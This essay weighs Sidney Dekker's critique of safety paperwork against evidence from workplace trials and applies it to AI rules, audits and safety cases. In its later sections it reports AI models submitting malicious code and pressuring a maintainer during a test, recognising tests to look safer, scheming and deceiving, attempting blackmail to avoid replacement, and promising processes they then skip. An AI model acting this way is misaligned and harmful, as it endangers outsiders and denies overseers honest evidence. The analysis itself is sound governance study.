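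The trial suggests that a supermarket can drop a lot of its internal safety paperwork without an obvious increase in injuries. With ten stores in each group, it could easily have missed a small increase, and supermarkets are fairly safe to begin with. Even so, nobody could point to a benefit the safety pack had provided. Oberg made the modest recommendation that Woolworths shorten the pack, move its administrative and legal parts into a self-audit that store managers already completed, and offer the workshops more widely.

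The result agrees with a ranking of construction safety measures by Hallowell and Gambatese, which Dekker and Pitzer cite. Support from senior managers, careful selection of subcontractors and employee involvement ranked highest. Job hazard analyses, site inspections and safety meetings ranked in the middle, and written policies, record-keeping and emergency planning were among the lowest. The ranking relies on estimates by a panel of experts, so it too is evidence of what knowledgeable people believe.

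### Rules that reduced injuries

The best evidence against this view comes from California, where the state safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared them with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. Random selection avoids the bias that arises when inspectors choose workplaces with known problems, which makes this a much stronger design than the Woolworths trial.

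Most Australian states and territories adopted a common safety law in 2012 and 2013, while Victoria and Western Australia kept their own, which created a natural experiment. *Do standardised workplace health and safety laws and increased enforcement activities reduce...* (Bilgrami, Cutler and Sinha, 2021) uses a national household survey to compare how workers' compensation changed in the two groups. The new law and the stricter enforcement that accompanied it reduced a worker's chance of receiving compensation in the past year by 0.9 percentage points, and by 2.9 to 3.6 points in construction. The main result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers cannot rule out that heavier penalties led employers to discourage claims. They think fewer injuries are the main reason for the drop, because national injury figures also fell.

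Bilgrami and colleagues also review older research. Early American studies found little effect from safety standards, but later ones found a larger one. In one, inspections that ended in a penalty reduced injuries by 19 to 24 per cent a year in mid-sized workplaces. Another found that stricter standards for fall-protection equipment reduced injuries.

These studies show that safety rules can be useful, which Dekker does not deny. A public inspector who fines a company for an unguarded saw gets the saw guarded, but a company that makes its workers fill in a risk card before using the saw may change nothing. The Australian law fits part of his argument, since it sets broad duties and outcomes instead of prescribing every method, and one of its aims was to reduce the burden on companies working in several states. The findings do weaken his position on blame and punishment, because penalties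 seem to work and he would rather have regulators ask about a company's capacities than check its compliance.

The surgical checklist is a fairer test of paperwork, because it consists of items that a team goes through and confirms. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced it in eight hospitals in eight countries, where deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. They compared each hospital with its own past, without a control group. When Ontario adopted checklists across the province, Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined 101 hospitals and found that deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain, and that complications hardly changed.

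Surgeons in Ontario had the same calm moment before an operation that Dekker and Pitzer credit for the checklist's success, so it can't explain the Ontario result. One possible explanation is that Ontario's patients were already much less likely to die than those in the first study, so there was less to gain. Another is that the province required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and a team can tick every item without having the conversation the list is meant to start. The second explanation is very close to Dekker's account of compliance, but the Ontario figures do not show which of the two is right.

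### The critics

The psychologist Dominic Cooper objects that Dekker and his allies have not shown that their alternative works. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) examines Safety Differently together with related approaches such as Safety-II, Hollnagel's proposal to study why work usually goes well. He calls their main ideas untested propositions and writes that no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether any of them is valid. One supporter describes Safety Differently as a way of seeing the world, but even then it should yield predictions that someone can test. Cooper adds that involving employees and treating them as part of the solution is not new, because national safety laws already provide for it. Yet regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand have taken up these ideas.

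In his 2020 article, Dekker acknowledges that successes in cutting back safety systems "seldom meet criteria for published 'evidence'" because they come from practical experience. He reports that one organization cut its safety management system to a tenth of its former size, but he does not say what happened to its accidents. Yet he said in his interview with Risk XXI that science, data and empirical evidence had pushed him into his position. The data may have persuaded him that the old methods had stopped working, but that would not show that the new ones work better. His explanation for the lack of published evidence would also be more convincing if the changes were hard to study, though a company can count injuries before and after removing a rule, just as it can when it adds one.

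Both camps have commercial interests. Cooper's firm advises companies on behavioural safety, which tries to change how workers act and which Dekker and Pitzer criticize. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, reports, without taking a side, a complaint that research and business in this field are so entangled that researchers have an extra reason to advertise their differences. He also points out that the debate between "Safety-I" and "Safety-II" really has only one party, since Hollnagel invented the label "Safety-I" and hardly anyone applies it to their own work.

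Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who studied the Macondo blowout, argues in *Safety Anarchism, Safety-II and Major Accident Risk* that Dekker's and Hollnagel's central ideas are irrelevant to major accident risk and may even be dangerous. Dekker and Pitzer quote an earlier article in which Hopkins rejected the idea that safety decisions should depend mainly on frontline workers' own assessments, because workers "may not fully understand the hazards and the controls". They see this as the old prejudice that planners are smart and workers are dumb.

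Hopkins's worry applies even to intelligent workers. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which a hazard causes an accident only after passing through holes in several barriers. A fault in one barrier can have no effect for years while the others hold. A crew might therefore work for a long time with a broken alarm or a valve that no longer closes, and conclude from experience that this was fine. Workers notice a bad box cutter within weeks, but in a refinery someone has to check each barrier on a schedule and write down the result, however pointless it seems to the people on shift.

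Dekker's best reply is that disasters also happen when organizations trust procedure over expertise. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA's managers deflected engineers' concerns about a foam strike, and investigators later told the agency to defer to its technical experts again. BP had cut several thousand American jobs before the explosion at Texas City, and many experienced engineers had left. These are good reasons to listen to engineers, and Hopkins could accept them all, but they don't justify letting a refinery do without its own rules for testing valves. A year-long trial in 20 refineries would be too small and too short to reveal the danger of going without them.

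## What do these arguments imply for AI rules, audits and checklists?

Dekker does not appear to have applied his argument about safety bureaucracy to AI governance. His *Safety Theater* (2025) returns to what he calls compliance clutter, but none of its eleven chapter titles mentions AI. He comes closest in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), written with David Woods, who studies how people work with automation. The article is about machines that act correctly on a mistaken picture of the world, a danger that grows as people give autonomous systems more authority.

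Dekker and Woods give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had left the software out of the aircraft's safety case, so its engineers saw no reason to add the usual protection against a faulty sensor. Dekker and Woods want companies to put misbehaving automation at the top of their risk analyses, tests and assurance work. Dekker is better known for wanting less paperwork, but here he asks for more assurance. Applying his two books to AI rules is therefore an inference, and he might not accept all of it.

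### Rituals without evidence

Other researchers have applied safety science to AI and reached some of the same conclusions. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with the organizations behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) They call much of the auditing and documentation of models "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because people do it without evidence that it improves safety. For example, there are many competing formats for documenting a dataset or a model's limits, but little research on whether these documents leave anyone better informed about risk.

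They also warn of symbolic compliance, in which an organization adopts the appearance of safety without changing its practices. Some employers responded to sexual harassment rules this way, producing only the minimum documentation required. A checklist should get people to look for risks and talk about them, but in computing it often becomes a standard to pass. Kroll and colleagues take the idea of the empty ritual from Michael Power, whose work on auditing also anticipated Dekker's.

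Kroll and colleagues would still keep the documents. Investigators need records to trace a failure back to the decision behind it, and a document can improve a design if the team argues over it while the design can still change. Like Dekker and Pitzer, Kroll and colleagues work backwards from disasters, so they can't say how common empty rituals are in AI companies.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) criticizes checking only the model. Following the engineer Nancy Leveson, he argues that safety belongs to the whole system, including the people who use the software and the institutions around them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and lost their homes. A more accurate model would have accused fewer families, but those wrongly accused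 would still have needed a way to contest the accusation.

Dobbe also doubts that human oversight, which regulators often require, protects people as much as it seems to. The overseer may just approve what the software proposes, then take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. Dekker makes a similar complaint about the "take five" card. But Dobbe's remedy is to identify hazards in advance and enforce constraints on every part of the system, which requires a planner who can see the whole system, and Dekker doubts that anyone can.

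### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, expects it to take full effect in 2028. The main dates appear in Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026):

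- Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since the same day.
- From 2 December 2027, most high-risk systems in eight listed areas, which include hiring and education, must meet requirements on risk management, data and human oversight.

The rules for high-risk AI built into products that the EU already regulates follow in August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and only gain time.

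Technical standards will specify what the high-risk requirements mean, and a company that follows an officially recognized standard can presume that it complies. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it write a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they will test for and the safeguards they will apply, and send the AI Office a report on each model. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and makes them liable for breaking it. Several companies already had frameworks. Safety cases and outside audits of these companies are still largely voluntary.

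Much of this resembles the functional rules that *Compliance Capitalism* describes. If Dekker is right, companies' internal paperwork will grow even where the law is short. A company that is liable for breaking its own framework also has a reason to write a vague one.

### Can a safety case become a fantasy document?

Dekker and Pitzer count many safety cases as fantasy documents, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers produce safety cases and that governments consider using them to judge compliance. It concedes that safety techniques still need a lot of research, and that developers and regulators have yet to build the capacity to review the arguments. Regulators who can't find the flaws in a long safety case will tend to judge it by its length.

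Silicon Valley Bank shows how such a document can be wrong without anyone forging it. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in the run that followed. An AI company whose model fails a test can also revise the test, and bad revisions are hard to spot because revising the test is sometimes right.

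One defence is to assign someone to attack the argument, though experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when the others see the dissent as a formality. The critic needs independence, access to the evidence and some power over the decision.

Kroll and colleagues describe another defence, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and when a service exceeds this "error budget", the team postpones new features. A manager can override the rule but must then explain the decision in a written review. For AI, the equivalent would be a safety case that states beforehand which finding would stop the release. The method works for outages partly because they cost the company money, whereas a danger to people outside the company may not cost it anything.

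### Can a good test score mislead?

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, reports that these models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested.

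The lower attack rate may mean that the newer models are better behaved, or only that they are better at recognizing tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model attacks in 30 per cent of the test runs it doesn't recognize as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognizes a fifth of the tests, the measured attack rate is 24 per cent. If it recognizes four fifths, the rate drops to 6 per cent, although the model would behave no better outside the laboratory. The institute's finding does not show how much each explanation contributes.

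An injury count becomes misleading in a similar way when workers learn what it is used for. But the institute published the models' remarks next to the attack rate, while a company's injury statistics don't show how many cuts miners treated in the toilets. Excluding the runs in which a model mentions a test would help only a little, since a model may recognize a test without saying so. More realistic tests would help more, but the July test was realistic because it used the open internet, and that let malicious code reach a stranger's project.

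A model's statements about its conduct are also poor evidence of how it acts. When the institute asked Mythos 5 separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that AI systems readily promise to follow a prescribed process and then don't. It attributes this to training that rewards the text a model produces and ignores its actions, and recommends auditing what the system did, as investigators do with cockpit recorders. It also cites the surgical checklist as a precedent, but the checklist is a weaker comparison because, unlike a flight recorder, it depends on someone filling it in.

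### An audit market

The European Commission puts the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills's *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026). Companies will sell help with compliance. The Act limits the compulsory part of that market, since the makers of most high-risk systems in the eight areas may assess their own compliance. But customers who cannot inspect a supplier's AI will want a certificate, just as a railway wants documents from its contractors. Companies can already be certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. Kroll and colleagues write that how to make sure such systems work in practice is still an open research question.

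*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of the largest AI developers' safety and security practices. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes a narrower check of whether these developers follow their own frameworks, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. *The AI regulator's toolbox* warns that licences could create misplaced trust, making regulators overconfident and helping companies sell harmful unregulated products, as has happened in financial services.

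An auditor whom the company selects and pays is less free to report bad news than the Californian safety inspectors were. The arguments in *Compliance Capitalism* therefore count much more against a private market in certificates than against public inspectors, and they do not prove that AI audits are useless.

### The documents behind one release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It is an old model by now, but its release was well documented, including in an unfavourable outside review. The table applies three questions to the main documents.

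| Document | Who used it | What it could change | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework | Anthropic's leadership | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards | Serious harm from a model that the policy had cleared |
| Report on the stricter safeguards for this model | Anthropic's leadership, then outside researchers | Whether the filters and security were good enough | Someone reliably gets past the filters, or steals the model |
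| Evaluation of an early version by Apollo Research, an outside testing group | Anthropic's developers | Whether to release that version | Different results from a repeat with new scenarios |
| System card, a long public report on the tests | Customers, researchers and journalists | Whether to use or trust the model | Outside tests of the released model, or its conduct in use |

Apollo's evaluation holds up best against these arguments. Apollo found that the early version of the model schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic kept training the model and reported that the final version did this much less. The evaluation clearly mattered, although Anthropic itself judged when the problem was fixed.

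The safeguards report also had some practical use. Anthropic had not established that the model could seriously help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, so it added filters and tightened security. Outsiders could then attack the filters and report what got through.

The policy is harder to assess because the clearest sign of a mistake would come after the harm. About a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its security requirement so that it no longer covered some insiders. This may have been a sensible correction, since stopping a determined employee who already has access is very difficult, but to an outsider it looks the same as weakening the requirement in order to meet it.

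The system card is mainly useful to people outside the company, whom the definition of safety clutter hardly considers. In it, the company disclosed that the model often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being replaced. A company interested only in looking good would have left that out. Having to publish the results may also make developers test more carefully. The card could still be called clutter because it appeared on the day of the release, too late to change that decision.

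### Where the analogy fails

Harm to outsiders matters much more in AI than in Dekker's examples. A miner who ignores a silly rule mostly risks hurting himself, and he knows the job. The Dutch families did not work for the tax authority, and the software maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test. AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that when a man with a flag had to walk ahead of motor cars, people had no need to learn how to behave around traffic. But the flag protected pedestrians who had not chosen to buy a car, and some of them would have been hurt while learning by experience.

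AI developers also have few accidents to learn from. Dekker wants organizations to trust people who have seen a job go right and wrong for years, but nobody has that experience with a new model. Incident reports could partly make up for this. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the Act requires reports of serious incidents involving general-purpose models but defines a serious incident only for AI systems. More paperwork of this kind, with a clear definition of a serious incident, would probably make AI safer.

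Commercial pressure weakens the case for deferring to experts. At NASA, managers overruled engineers who had little to gain from a launch. An AI researcher, by contrast, may own shares in the company and believe a competitor will release a similar model next month. Kroll and colleagues see talk of an "AI race" as a sign of the rush cultures that preceded earlier disasters. They conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, regulation or some other outside force has to bind the company.

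Hopkins's objection applies most directly to catastrophic risk. Like a refinery valve, a safeguard against the theft of a dangerous model may do nothing visible for years, and the staff who maintain it will be tempted to call it clutter. A company could try dropping a dataset form in one of Dekker's micro-experiments, but not the containment of a model that can attack computer networks. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, wants the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026). Kroll and colleagues are less help here, because they reject talk of existential risk as speculation that distracts from present harms.

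### Fixed rules or flexible arguments?

A fixed rule requires every company to do the same thing, such as reporting an incident within a set number of days. Inspectors, journalists and courts can all check whether a company complied. Small companies know what they have to do, and large ones can't avoid it by arguing. A safety case lets a company choose its own method and defend it. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but the company then knows far more about the argument than the official who has to judge it.

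The AI Act mixes the two approaches. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects its flexible terms, such as "state-of-the-art" and "acceptable residual risk", to the older regulatory principle that companies must make risks as low as reasonably practicable. That principle works only if someone can say what is practicable. *Scaling AI regulation* points out that regulators ask companies to prove that a model won't be misused, which nobody yet knows how to do. A fixed rule would not solve this problem either, because it would probably prescribe a test that developers soon learn to pass.

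So fixed rules make most sense for duties that are easy to verify and will not become outdated quickly: reporting incidents, keeping automatic logs, giving outside testers access and naming a person who can stop a release. Regulators should use a safety case to judge whether a particular model is safe enough, provided they can afford reviewers who understand it. Lawmakers can also correct their mistakes. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) rejects the assumption that a government has only one chance to regulate AI and must choose between bad rules now and no rules.

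A developer could test its less important documents as Woolworths did. It might drop a form in a randomly chosen half of its teams and plant known faults in every team's work. If reviewers without the form caught as many faults as those with it, the company could stop using the form.
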